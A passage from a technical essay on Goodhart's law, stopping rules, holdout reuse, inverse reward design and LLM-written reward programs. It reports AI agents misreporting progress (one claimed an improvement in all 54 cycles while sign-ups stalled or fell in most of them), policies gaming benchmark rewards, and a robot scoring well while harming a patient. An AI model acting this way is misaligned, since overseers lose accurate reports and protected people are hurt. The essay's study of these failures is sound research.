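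Proposition 4 accounts for the time between the human's observations but assumes that each one shows the current state. If the well-being figures are always one full interval old, the robot can move for twice as long before anyone can respond, so it must move at half the speed. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimisation turns harmful, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimisation. A human who revises the proxy doesn't need to know where that point is, only how far the robot can safely go before the next observation. But that distance depends on the gaps between sensitivities and on how sharply utility and cost curve, so the human can't calculate it without knowing the utility function. The theorem guarantees that a safe speed exists, but people have to guess what it is, which is a reason to start slowly with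 a real system.

The model also assumes that the robot immediately pursues each new proxy exactly as written. Maier and colleagues dispute this for trained systems. Training data are finite, the system has limited capacity, and training stops before it reaches the optimum, so the system's behavior would differ somewhat from what the objective calls for even if the objective were perfect. Revising the objective leaves these errors in place. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the robot must not hinder the human's ability to change the proxy, a condition their model assumes is met.

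Finally, the robot in this model can always return to an earlier state. After diversity has fallen to 3.74, a new proxy can restore it to 5 with no penalty, because the set of feasible states never changes. Suppose instead that neglecting diversity permanently drives away some users, so that the squares of the attributes can total only 80. The best feasible state is then 4.47 on every attribute, with a utility of 17.9. That is less than the feed's utility of 18.6 before any optimisation, and no later proxy can recover the difference. Trained policies can also recover poorly from overoptimisation, even after engineers correct the reward.

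In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) analyses an extreme version of this problem. In each round an agent sees a situation and either abstains, for a reward of zero, or commits, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. Any algorithm that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. A speed limit doesn't prevent this, because a single action can do unlimited damage before anyone has looked at a result. Plaut's algorithm instead abstains in unfamiliar situations, and its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds when the situations are drawn independently from one distribution. But the bound on its regret worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, and if every situation is far from anything familiar, no algorithm can safely find out where committing would earn a positive reward.

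## When should optimisation stop for a revision?

Neth's advice to stop when things start getting worse requires somebody to notice that they have, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's speed limit depends on a utility function that nobody can write down. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for stopping before the true reward starts to fall. The only fact about the purpose that the rule needs is a limit on how far the proxy and the true reward can disagree. The rule follows from a geometric account of why the true reward falls.

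### Policies as points, rewards as directions

Suppose the feed has two kinds of visit, morning and evening, and can show either a news item or a long essay. A policy fixes the probability of each choice at each kind of visit. Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy $\pi$ by how often it takes each action $a$ in each state $s$, counting later steps for less:

$$\eta^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\;a_t=a).$$

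A policy's *occupancy measure* $\eta^\pi$ lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The feed's occupancy measure has four entries. If $R$ lists the reward for each action in each state, the policy's expected total reward is $J_R(\pi)=\eta^\pi\cdot R$, the sum of each frequency times its reward.

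Each list gives the coordinates of a point. The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are policies that always do the same thing in a given state. On a face, some frequency is zero, so the policy never takes some action, such as showing essays in the evening. A reward function is a direction through the solid, and the best policy under that reward is the point furthest in that direction. The angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward measures the mismatch between them, and at zero degrees they rank all policies the same way.

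Training on the proxy moves the point roughly in the proxy's direction. Inside the solid, the point moves in a straight line, and the true reward rises too as long as the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. When the point reaches a face, it can't keep going straight, so it slides along the face in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which may lower the true reward.

In a two-dimensional example, the proxy points due east and the true reward points 40 degrees north of east. The path runs east until it meets a wall whose perpendicular points 20 degrees north of east. Before the wall, each unit of distance adds 1 to the proxy and 0.77 to the true reward. The path then follows the wall 70 degrees south of east, where each unit adds 0.34 to the proxy and subtracts 0.34 from the true reward. If the perpendicular had pointed 50 degrees north of east, the path would have turned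 less sharply and the true reward would have kept rising, though slowly. In general, the true reward can fall only if its angle to the proxy is larger than the angle between the proxy and the wall's perpendicular.

A real optimisation path hits many walls. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path, because it meets each new wall more squarely than the last. Each turn is therefore riskier than the one before, which is how they explain why harder optimisation does more damage. Shrinking proxy gains are also a warning that anyone can see without measuring the purpose.

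### The stopping rule

Suppose the designers don't know the true reward's direction but are sure it lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy's. If a training step makes an angle $\psi$ with the proxy, then in the worst case it makes an angle $\psi+\theta$ with the true reward. The step can do harm only if that sum exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as $\cos\psi<\sin\theta$. Since $\cos\psi$ is just the proxy gain per unit of distance, suitably scaled, the designers can calculate it. Corollary 1 says to stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

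$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta^{\pi_{i+1}}-\eta^{\pi_i}\rVert}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert M_\tau R_1\rVert .$$

Here $R_1$ is the proxy reward, $\pi_i$ and $\pi_{i+1}$ are successive policies in training, $J_{R_1}$ is expected proxy reward, $\eta$ is the occupancy measure, and the double bars denote length. The matrix $M_\tau$ strips out the part of the reward that no change of policy can affect. The left side is how much proxy reward the next step buys per unit of change in behaviour, and the right side is the least it must buy to be safe. (The pseudocode printed in the paper has this inequality the wrong way round, so that training would carry on exactly when it ought to stop.)

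In the flat example, $\theta$ is 40 degrees and the threshold is $\sin 40^\circ = 0.64$. The proxy gains 1 per unit before the wall and 0.34 after it, so training stops at the wall. But the same proxy and bound also allow a true reward 40 degrees *south* of east, and under that reward sliding along the wall would have added 0.87 per unit. The rule picks the policy along the path with the best worst case, so the designers give up whatever they would have gained if the worst case did not hold.

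Karwowski and colleagues measured how much reward is lost by stopping early in small simulated worlds, which included grids, a grid with a cliff, branching trees and randomly generated environments. They drew a true reward and an unrelated random one, blended the two to make ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward, and optimised each proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell. With the stopping rule it never fell, but some reward was lost by stopping early. The average loss was highest in the grid with a cliff, at 44%, and lowest in the random environments, at 10%. The median loss in the random environments was only about 0.1%, so a minority of bad cases accounts for most of their average.

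That is a lot to give up when four cases in five had no drop to prevent. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule only where avoiding a drop is essential. The 19.3% also depends on which environments and proxies they chose, so it is weak evidence of how often a drop would occur in a real system.

The simulations also had the advantage of a known angle. In other settings someone has to estimate it, for instance by having experts judge a sample of policies and comparing their verdicts with the proxy. Overestimating the angle stops training too early, while underestimating it voids the guarantee and can lead to a result as bad as having no rule. In large systems, occupancy measures also take a lot of computation to approximate.

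### Asking for a better proxy instead of stopping

In the same experiments, the true reward peaked later when the proxy was closer to it, so a better proxy can be optimised for longer. An appendix to the paper uses this result in a procedure for revision. The procedure assumes an oracle, which is a resource-intensive source of information about the true reward. Given the current proxy and its bound $\theta_i$, the oracle returns a new proxy $R_{i+1}$ with a new bound $\theta_{i+1}$, and the bounds shrink towards zero over repeated calls.

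1. Start from a random policy and a random proxy, with $\theta$ at 90 degrees.
2. Find the step that raises the current proxy fastest.
3. If the stopping rule forbids that step, call the oracle, and keep calling it until there is a step the rule allows.
4. Take the step as far as the next wall and return to 2.

According to Proposition 6, this procedure ends at the best policy for the *true* reward. No step can lower the true reward. Because the polytope has finitely many faces, a small enough angle ensures that moving along a face never raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. The procedure then stops calling the oracle.

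The proof seems to have a gap. The procedure also ends when it reaches the best policy for the current proxy, and if $\theta$ is still 30 degrees then, a neighbouring corner may have a higher true reward. Continuing to call the oracle there would fix this, because once the proxy is close enough to the true reward, its best corner is also best for the true reward.

 

The procedure calls for new evidence only when two rewards that fit the current bound imply different next steps. If they imply the same step, a flawed proxy is good enough for now and revising it would be wasted effort. In language-model training, calling the oracle might mean collecting fresh human ratings and retraining the reward model. But fresh ratings don't come with a guaranteed angle. Karwowski and colleagues also report no experiments with the procedure.

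### A gap can be nothing but noise

Without a trustworthy angle, people have to compare the proxy with an outside check and decide whether the difference matters. Revising as soon as the check comes in below the proxy would mean revising sound proxies too.

Regressional Goodhart is the clearest case. Suppose the purpose and the noise in the proxy are both normally distributed with mean zero and variance one, and an optimiser draws candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

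| Candidates tried | Expected score of the winner | Expected true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The best of 1,000 candidates has a proxy score of about 4.6 and a true value of about 2.3. The gap between score and value triples from the first row to the last, but nothing is wrong with the proxy, because more search keeps finding better candidates. Changing the objective wouldn't help, though more precise measurement would.

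The warning sign is a proxy that keeps rising while the outside check stays flat or falls. In the table, the check should rise about half as fast as the proxy. Detecting a departure from this takes repeated measurements at several stages of the search, because a single fresh measurement of the winner, as noisy as the proxy, would typically land about 1.2 points above or below 2.3.

Even a flat check is ambiguous, because picking the highest of several noisy scores still produces a rising record if all the candidates are equally good. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) describes an AI agent that ran 27 rounds of attempts to improve a robot-control model, with a fixed target of 70% success on ten simulated tasks. In round 2, a model scored 63% over 100 trials, and no later model beat it. When Yu pooled 1,200 trials of the same model, its success rate was 56.5%. Yu calculates that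 the best of 27 such readings overstates the true success rate by 9.8 points on average. The objective was fine, but each reading needed more trials.

Checking repeatedly and stopping at the first good result makes false promotions more likely. In Yu's simulations, an ordinary significance test applied after every 100 trials, up to 1,200, had a 16% chance of promoting a model that was no better, instead of the intended 5%. A test designed to remain valid however often the results are checked cut false promotions to 0.7% and still caught a real 8-point improvement 86% of the time, after 700 trials on average.

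A selection method can avoid false promotions and still choose poorly. Yu also compared eight successive versions of another model, selecting on five tasks and judging on the other five. Taking the last version beat every selection method by 5.6 to 10.0 points, because the two sets of tasks favoured different versions. The last version happened to be the best in that run, so the result doesn't justify ignoring measurements in general, but it shows that careful statistics can't make up for testing on the wrong tasks.

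### How an outside check wears out

An outside check is trustworthy because the optimiser's choices don't depend on it. It loses some of that independence each time somebody acts on its result. In machine learning, the standard outside check is the holdout set, data kept out of training to test the finished model. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that people rarely use a holdout set only once. They test a model, adjust it based on the score, and test again.

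How much this matters depends on whether the candidates were fixed in advance. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from the standard bound for $k$ models chosen before anyone looks at the $n$ holdout examples. The probability that any measured error rate is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

The error this allows grows only with the square root of $\log k$, so testing many more models increases it only slightly. The bound no longer applies when later models can depend on earlier scores, and Blum and Hardt give a simple attack that makes the error grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$. Without knowing any of the hidden answers, an attacker submits random yes-or-no answers, keeps the submissions that score at least half, and takes a majority vote among them. Each kept submission agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines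 these small advantages.

With 4,000 holdout examples, the numbers work out as follows:

| Scores released | Largest error, with 95% confidence, if candidates are fixed in advance | Typical error produced by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 points | 3.6 points |
| 1,000 | 3.6 points | 11 points |
| 4,000 | 3.9 points | 21 points |

After 1,000 scores, pure guesswork appears to be right about 61% of the time, though on fresh examples it would be right only half the time. The feed's engineers could unintentionally produce a similarly inflated result by trying many small ranking changes on one batch of survey answers and combining those that did well.

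How much a holdout wears out depends on how much information people learn from it. Dwork and colleagues observe that if people have learned $b$ bits from the holdout, they could have received at most $2^b$ different sets of answers, so a test has to be reliable in all $2^b$ cases. Suppose engineers test 20 candidates on those 4,000 examples, choosing each after seeing the previous results. If they learn only "accept" or "reject" each time, the argument guarantees errors below about 4.7 points with 95% confidence. If they see exact scores, that bound rises to about 14 points.

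Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism builds on this. It releases a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Since there is room for only so many improvements, few distinct histories are possible. With a well-chosen margin the error in the best score is at most of order

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3},$$

which barely grows with the number of submissions. The guarantee is loose at ordinary sizes: for 1,000 submissions and 4,000 examples it permits an error of about 22 points, more than the attack above achieves against exact scores. The Ladder did much better than its guarantee when Blum and Hardt ran the attack against it, showing only a small bias.

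Dwork and colleagues' own method, Thresholdout, gives the holdout an explicit budget. It compares a model's average score on the training data with its score on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from the budget. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided few of them reveal overfitting. The constants are again impractically large. Guaranteeing errors below 10 points over 1,000 questions, with a budget of ten, would take about 17 million examples. The theorem is more useful for its design idea of deducting from the budget only when the two scores disagree.

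In practice, reusing a validation set often causes less overfitting than these worst cases. Blum and Hardt examined a photo-rating contest on the competition site Kaggle, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, and found little overfitting to the public leaderboard. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) investigates why AI research agents often avoid it too. One agent searches freely using a validation set, and a second must reproduce the result from only a short prompt and the training data. An improvement that can be reproduced this way can't depend on much memorised detail about the validation set. The same agents did overfit when the experimenters gave them access to the validation data.

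Designers of self-improving agents have begun to limit what the agents can learn from the check. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) releases only the decision to accept or reject a change, and divides a fixed allowance for error across all possible sequences of decisions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) keeps the held-out cases away from the agents and takes only a single pass rate from them after each round. In its largest test, the pass rate rose 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The paper treats this as real evidence of generalisation, but the held-out gain amounts to two cases. Its other holdouts had four to eight cases, and the paper concedes that these can reveal little except gross failure.

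Collecting fresh evidence prevents overfitting to old data. If the feed's owners survey new readers every month, engineers can't overfit to last month's answers, but the survey question can still become a worse measure of the feed's purpose once they use it to select rankings.

### When agent loops miss the turn

Letting the optimiser report on its own progress avoids the need for an outside check, but *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) found such reports worthless in a small experiment. An AI agent edited a website's sign-up pages to attract more sign-ups, and a simulator it couldn't access counted how many users would have signed up. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups stayed level or fell in 56% of them.

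One run shows how the error develops. The agent removed some unnecessary steps and wrote a clearer headline, and sign-ups rose from 33 to 104 in three cycles. Then it added social proof, an extra email field and a testimonial, all standard marketing advice, and sign-ups fell to 91. It described all six changes as progress. Its judgement agreed with the simulator while large improvements were available, so an early check would have suggested that self-assessment was reliable.

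Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding which changes to keep, with three runs of six cycles each. Trusting the agent resulted in an average of 76.7 sign-ups. Using a stronger model that read the full pages, the changes and its own past verdicts resulted in 86.7, but that model accepted 40% of the harmful changes and rejected 38% of the helpful ones. Accepting only changes that raised the simulator's count resulted in 113. The stronger model made no such errors on a task with a written specification it could check for itself, so its errors on the sign-up task came from a lack of information.

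The simulator's perfect record at rejecting harmful changes is guaranteed, because the same sign-up count defined harm. Using the count to select changes also makes it a proxy, with its own faults. For example, removing email verification raised the count, so the change passed. The stronger model's objection that this would only inflate unverified sign-ups might have been right for a real business. Another variant fits the theory of holdouts well. When the agent was told only whether each change had passed, without the numbers, it averaged 110 sign-ups, almost as good as 113. With three runs per arrangement, the difference could easily be chance.

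A check can also become stricter as the search goes on. *Adaptive Proxy Evaluation for Autonomously Improving ML Agents*, by Baskaran, Hebbar and colleagues, describes a system for agents that can't train every candidate model fully and so judge them on shorter runs or less data. The system scores all candidates under identical conditions and moves to longer, more faithful tests as the search converges. This makes sense because early candidates differ enough for a rough test to separate them, while late ones differ by less than a rough test's error. In one 12-hour run on a task of predicting pressure in a medical ventilator, the system reached an average error of 0.1354, better than all earlier methods. But making a test stricter won't help if it measures the wrong quantity.

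An average can be wrong in this way. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, describe "aggregate-verifier inversion", in which the candidate with the best overall score breaks the system. Their agent was improving the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. The model predicted too much fire in several regions that seldom burn, so the obvious fix was to suppress predicted fire everywhere, but that also suppresses it in boreal forest, which does burn.

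| Candidate | Global score | Change in boreal score |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 |

The global scores differ by 0.0007, which is within the noise, but the boreal scores differ by 0.082, which is far outside it. Repairs in other regions offset the boreal damage in the global average. A separate monitoring program with its own AI judge checked the regional results, rejected the top scorer and accepted the gentler candidate. The judge was the same model as the agent, so greater ability can't explain its better choice. It had the regional evidence and had played no part in producing the candidates. Srinivasan and Paragiri have one clean run of this kind, on a task they chose because it invites the failure. Anyone copying the method should also name the protected regions beforehand, since a search through enough regions will find one that got worse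 by chance.

Averages can also mislead people about the evaluator. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) considers a verifier that checks for one kind of fault, such as misleading headlines in the feed. A common audit measures how often the verifier scores a good article above a bad one. Suppose the verifier detects misleading headlines perfectly but can't detect other faults. If misleading headlines cause 90% of the bad articles, it scores 95% on this audit. As the feed improves and they cause only 10%, its score drops to 55%, barely better than chance, although the verifier hasn't changed. Engineers who replaced it because of that score would remove the feed's protection against misleading headlines. They would have to test it on misleading headlines alone to find out whether it still works.

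## How should contradicting evidence change the proxy?

The proxy may still be sound when the outside check contradicts it. The check can be wrong, or the optimiser may have stopped short of what the proxy rewards. In either case, engineers who revise the proxy are changing something that works. For example, a misleading audit could lead them to replace a good headline verifier.

### Finding the fault

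The first step is to examine the check that produced the evidence, because every later step relies on it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which language models write and revise reward code for simulated robots, and it reports several faulty checks in its own experiments. An AI judge scored video clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and some task descriptions were inaccurate. Two of the researchers also rated clips by eye. Their ratings of whether the robot had done its task tracked the benchmark score well for simple arm movements such as pressing a button (a correlation of 0.78), but poorly for robots assisting patients (0.36) and for humanoids (0.26). Much of what matters in those tasks doesn't show on video. One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch while at one point pressing on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to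 cause severe pain. Asking whether raters could see what they were rating is therefore worthwhile before acting on their ratings.

If the check holds up, a test from Ng (2018), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, separates a bad proxy from an unfinished optimiser. It requires one output $y^*$ that is better, according to the check, than the optimiser's output $y_{\text{out}}$. Score both on the proxy $S$:

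- If $S(y^*) > S(y_{\text{out}})$, the proxy ranks the pair correctly and the optimiser failed to find the better output. Work on the optimiser.
- If $S(y^*) \le S(y_{\text{out}})$, the proxy ranks the pair wrongly. Work on the proxy.

Ng's example is a helicopter learning to land with its engine off. If its landings are rougher than a human pilot's, the engineers score the pilot's landing with the helicopter's reward. The pilot's landing needn't be the best possible, only better than the helicopter's. Ng recommends repeating the test over many failures and counting how many point to the reward. If 95% do, even a perfect optimiser would remove only about 5% of the errors. In his lecture slides, Ng trains the helicopter in a simulator, which is another possible source of error. If a policy flies well in simulation but badly outdoors, the reward and the optimiser may both be good.

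The test shows where the error is, but not how best to fix it. A reward of one point for success and nothing otherwise never ranks a failure above a success, but an agent learning by trial and error may never happen to succeed. The optimiser is then at fault according to the test, but the easiest fix may be to use a proxy that rewards progress, as the penalty for thirst did in the experiments by Singh and colleagues.

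Some faults in a proxy are visible without running anything. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues devised eight sanity checks for reward functions, applied them to published work on self-driving cars, and found flaws in almost all of it.

### The proxy as evidence

Engineers who know the proxy is wrong still have to work out what the designer wanted. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced with the lava example, infers this from the proxy. The method assumes that the designer chose a proxy that led to good behaviour in the situations she had in mind, and identifies which purposes would have made that choice likely.

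Let $\phi(\xi)$ list the features of a course of behaviour $\xi$, such as the number of steps taken and the number of grass cells crossed. A reward is a set of weights $w$ on those features, so the total reward is $w^\top\phi(\xi)$. Write $\tilde w$ for the proxy's weights, $w^*$ for the true ones and $\tilde M$ for the world the designer was thinking of. If $\tilde\phi$ is the average list of features when the robot pursues $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$, the likelihood is

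$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right).$$

The number $\beta$ represents the designer's skill. At zero she picks proxies at random, and as it grows she almost always picks the best one. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate purpose $w$:

$$P(w^*=w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

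Here $P(w)$ is the probability of purpose $w$ before seeing the proxy, and $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have chosen. Dividing by $\tilde Z(w)$ stops the inference from favouring purposes under which any proxy would have scored well.

The designer's world contained no lava, so the lava feature is zero whatever the robot does there. The weight on lava therefore drops out of both the exponential and $\tilde Z(w)$. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot learns something about grass and dirt from the proxy but remains exactly as uncertain about lava as before. A robot that takes the proxy literally would instead treat the missing penalty as a decision that lava is harmless.

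Complaints and survey answers update the same probabilities. Suppose the feed's owners asked for satisfied readers, and the engineers think it equally likely that this means entertained readers or informed ones. A reader then complains that an amusing article taught them nothing. The engineers estimate that such a complaint has a probability of 0.1 if the purpose is entertainment and 0.6 if it is information. The probability of the second reading becomes

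$$\frac{0.5\times0.6}{0.5\times0.6+0.5\times0.1}\approx 0.86.$$

A second, independent complaint would raise it to 97%. If both complaints came from the same organised campaign, the second would add little. The engineers' beliefs about the purpose have changed, but the purpose has stayed the same.

The same calculation can include doubts about the check. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the complaint form is broken and produces such complaints half the time, whichever reading is correct. The two probabilities then become 0.22 and 0.57, and one complaint raises the probability of the second reading to only 72%. The engineers can therefore learn from the complaint without first deciding whether the proxy or the check is at fault.

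### Planning before the answer is known

With several purposes still possible, the robot has to act somehow. Suppose each step costs one point, the direct route takes five steps and crosses one lava cell, and the detour takes nine steps. The robot considers three weights for lava, all equally likely:

| Route | Lava is −10 | Lava is 0 | Lava is +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
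| Through the lava | −15 | −5 | 5 | −5 | −15 |
| Around it | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 |

The average favours the lava. Planning on the average uses only the mean weight, here zero, so the robot behaves as if it had taken the proxy literally and the inference was for nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot maximise the worst case over a sample of candidate purposes,

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\,\min_{w\in\{w_i\}} w^\top\phi(\xi),$$

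which sends it around.

The same table would keep the robot away from a pot of gold that the designer had forgotten to mention. Worst-case planning also depends on the reference point from which reward is measured. If the engineers measure every ranking of the feed against the present one, they can change it only when the new ranking is better under every candidate purpose, which may leave the feed as it is. In an early comparison by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the average behaviour in the designer's training world worked best as the reference point, though they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

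In their simulations, on maps with 5% lava, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally. This held even when the robots had only 50 raw sensor readings and no label for lava. They did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into grass, dirt or target. The classifier was fairly likely to label some lava cell as a target, so the inference had no sign that the cell was unfamiliar. The method also assumes that one of the candidate purposes is close to the truth and that the designer's errors follow a simple random pattern, so a designer who makes the same mistake every time will mislead it.

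### Getting better evidence from the designer

A single proxy for every situation is hard to write. Changing the weights to fix the robot's behaviour in one environment often breaks it in another, as Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, describe. They let the designer write a separate proxy $\tilde w_i$ for each environment $\tilde M_i$ and combine them as independent pieces of evidence:

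$$P(w \mid \text{all } N \text{ proxies}) \;\propto\; P(w)\times P(\tilde w_1 \mid w, \tilde M_1)\times\dots\times P(\tilde w_N \mid w, \tilde M_N).$$

The proxies may contradict one another, because each only has to work in the environment it was written for. Ratner and colleagues ran two studies, with 30 people setting rewards for a grid world and 60 for a robot arm. Writing separate proxies took 51.4% less time on average than writing one joint proxy, and regret in new environments was 69.8% lower. The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features, because the joint task was already easy with only two, and each separate task was as hard as the joint one with all five. Participants were shown the behaviour to aim for, which real designers have to imagine.

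This suggests a way to revise a proxy after a complaint. The engineers write a proxy that works in the situation that went wrong and combine it with the older evidence by multiplication, so the older evidence still counts.

They can also choose what to ask. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a flight-booking assistant. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the assistant's reward until it picks the $7 nonstop daytime flight. Because the assistant never wrongly chose an overnight flight, she doesn't notice that she never penalised them. Her finished reward can't reveal this preference, but she would reveal it if asked to choose between a reward that picks a $6 overnight flight and one that picks an $8 daytime flight. Ordinary tuning would never have made her compare those two flights, because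 both are worse than the one she already has.

The method picks the question $Q$ with the largest expected information gain. If $a$ is her answer and $D$ is everything learned so far, that gain is

$$\mathcal H[a \mid Q, D] - \mathbb E_{w^*}\,\mathcal H[a \mid Q, w^*],$$

where $\mathcal H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is high when the assistant can't predict the answer. The second subtracts the uncertainty Alice would have herself. A two-way question that the assistant can't predict and Alice can answer firmly is worth one bit. If the assistant is already 95% sure of her answer, the question is worth about 0.3 bits, and if she would answer by tossing a coin, it is worth nothing.

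In simulations, as few as five answers to small, randomly chosen questions led to better behaviour in new environments than standard inverse reward design, and well-chosen questions did better still. However, the simulated humans answered according to the same model that the method used to interpret them, and real people's answers will fit that model less neatly. Questions also can't help with a feature that is absent from the training environment, such as lava when the designer compares rewards on a map of grass and dirt.

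In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) treat revision as a process that may never end, and have the system propose the environment in which the designer's next revision would be most informative. They tested this on a simulated car changing lanes in traffic. The current proxy tended to fail in the proposed environments, even though they often looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles. In a study with 14 robotics experts, rewards revised on these cases led to fewer violations, such as collisions, than rewards revised on random cases or on the most crowded ones. In several of the most useful cases, the car broke none of the seven rules that He and Dragan used for scoring, but came unpleasantly close to hitting something.

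The method also covers a designer who realises that the proxy needs a new feature. It recomputes the probabilities for all her earlier proxies with the feature included. Where the feature varied in an old environment, the behaviour she accepted there is evidence about its weight. But the system can only propose environments from a supplied set, so it won't propose one with lava unless someone has thought to include it.

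### Editing the proxy directly

Engineers more often skip the inference and edit the proxy. For the feed, they could reweight its terms by making one complaint cancel twenty clicks, add a constraint that removes any article with too many complaints, or rewrite the score to count return visits. If the proxy is a reward model, they can retrain it on fresh preferences. Reweighting is enough when the proxy measures the right things but weights them wrongly. A constraint suits harms that no number of clicks should outweigh, but it is hard to state without exceptions. Slamming on the brakes, for example, is justified at the sight of an accident, which is partly why He and Dragan kept their seven rules out of the car's reward.

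Language models can now rewrite the proxy. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a simulator's source code and a task description, and asked for 16 reward programs. Their system trained a policy on each program and used a fixed task metric to select the best one. The system then gave GPT-4 data on how the value of each term in that program had changed during training, and GPT-4 wrote 16 variations, for five rounds in all. In one example, GPT-4 changed a constant from 20 to 30, replaced a raw distance with an exponential function of that distance, and added a penalty for spinning an object too fast.

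As written, that penalty is largest just above the speed limit and shrinks almost to nothing as the object spins faster, which is presumably an error in GPT-4's code. Eureka has no step that would catch this, since it selects programs by the metric alone. Its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, but this was measured by the same metric Eureka had used to choose among 80 candidates in each run.

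*InterEvolve* (Xu, Bian and colleagues, October 2026) removes the most time-consuming step. Its humanoid robot has a controller that can pursue a new reward without retraining, so testing a revision takes only a batch of simulated attempts.

1. A language model helps turn the request into a list of success criteria. For kicking a box to a mark, these include staying upright and keeping the hands off the box. The list then stays fixed, so the model can't make the task easier by rewriting it.
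2. The model writes a reward program, a series of stages that each have a reward and a condition for moving on.
3. In each round, it proposes new versions after reading which criteria failed and at what stage.
4. A numerical search tunes the constants in each version.
5. The best version and the current program each run three more times. The new one replaces the old only if its advantage is larger than the noise between runs and carries over to new starting positions.

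Across eight families of tasks, success meant satisfying every criterion in the same attempt:

| Reward program | Constants tuned | Structure revised | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a human | No | No | 8.0% |
| Written by a human | Yes | No | 18.0% |
| Model's first draft | No | No | 32.2% |
| Model's first draft | Yes | No | 34.6% |
| InterEvolve | Yes | Yes | 86.5% |

Tuning the first draft added 2.4 points, and revising its structure as well added another 52. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of revision, because the full system used three and a half times as much computing as tuning alone. Without tuning, the full system reached only 51.6%, because a good structure with bad constants is hard to tell from a bad one. Editing the current program also worked better than writing a new one each round, which reached 68.9%.

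These figures may help explain why *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found diminishing returns from extra rounds in the older methods. Most of those methods' rewards are weighted sums, and the later rounds mainly adjusted the weights. Of 30 design choices the paper tested, only four clearly helped, and they were simple ones such as summarising the feedback.

The criteria in InterEvolve and the metric in Eureka are still measurements, and fixing them doesn't turn them into the purpose. In the humanoid tasks of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, 9 of 67 trained policies reached at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these scored about as well. No revision judged by that benchmark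 would have corrected the fault, so someone outside the loop has to watch the robot.

### The objection to patching

InterEvolve's success rate rose from 32.2% to 75.0% and then 76.8%, fell to 73.6% in the third round, and rose again to 86.5%. It fell because fixing one criterion can break another. Critics of revision expect this kind of problem to persist, because each patch removes only an exploit that somebody has noticed, and the optimiser then finds another. After many patches, the proxy fits the record of past failures but may be no closer to the purpose.

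The objection has some theoretical support, since almost every proxy is hackable and a patched one probably is too. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* therefore suggests treating learned rewards as training aids rather than specifications.

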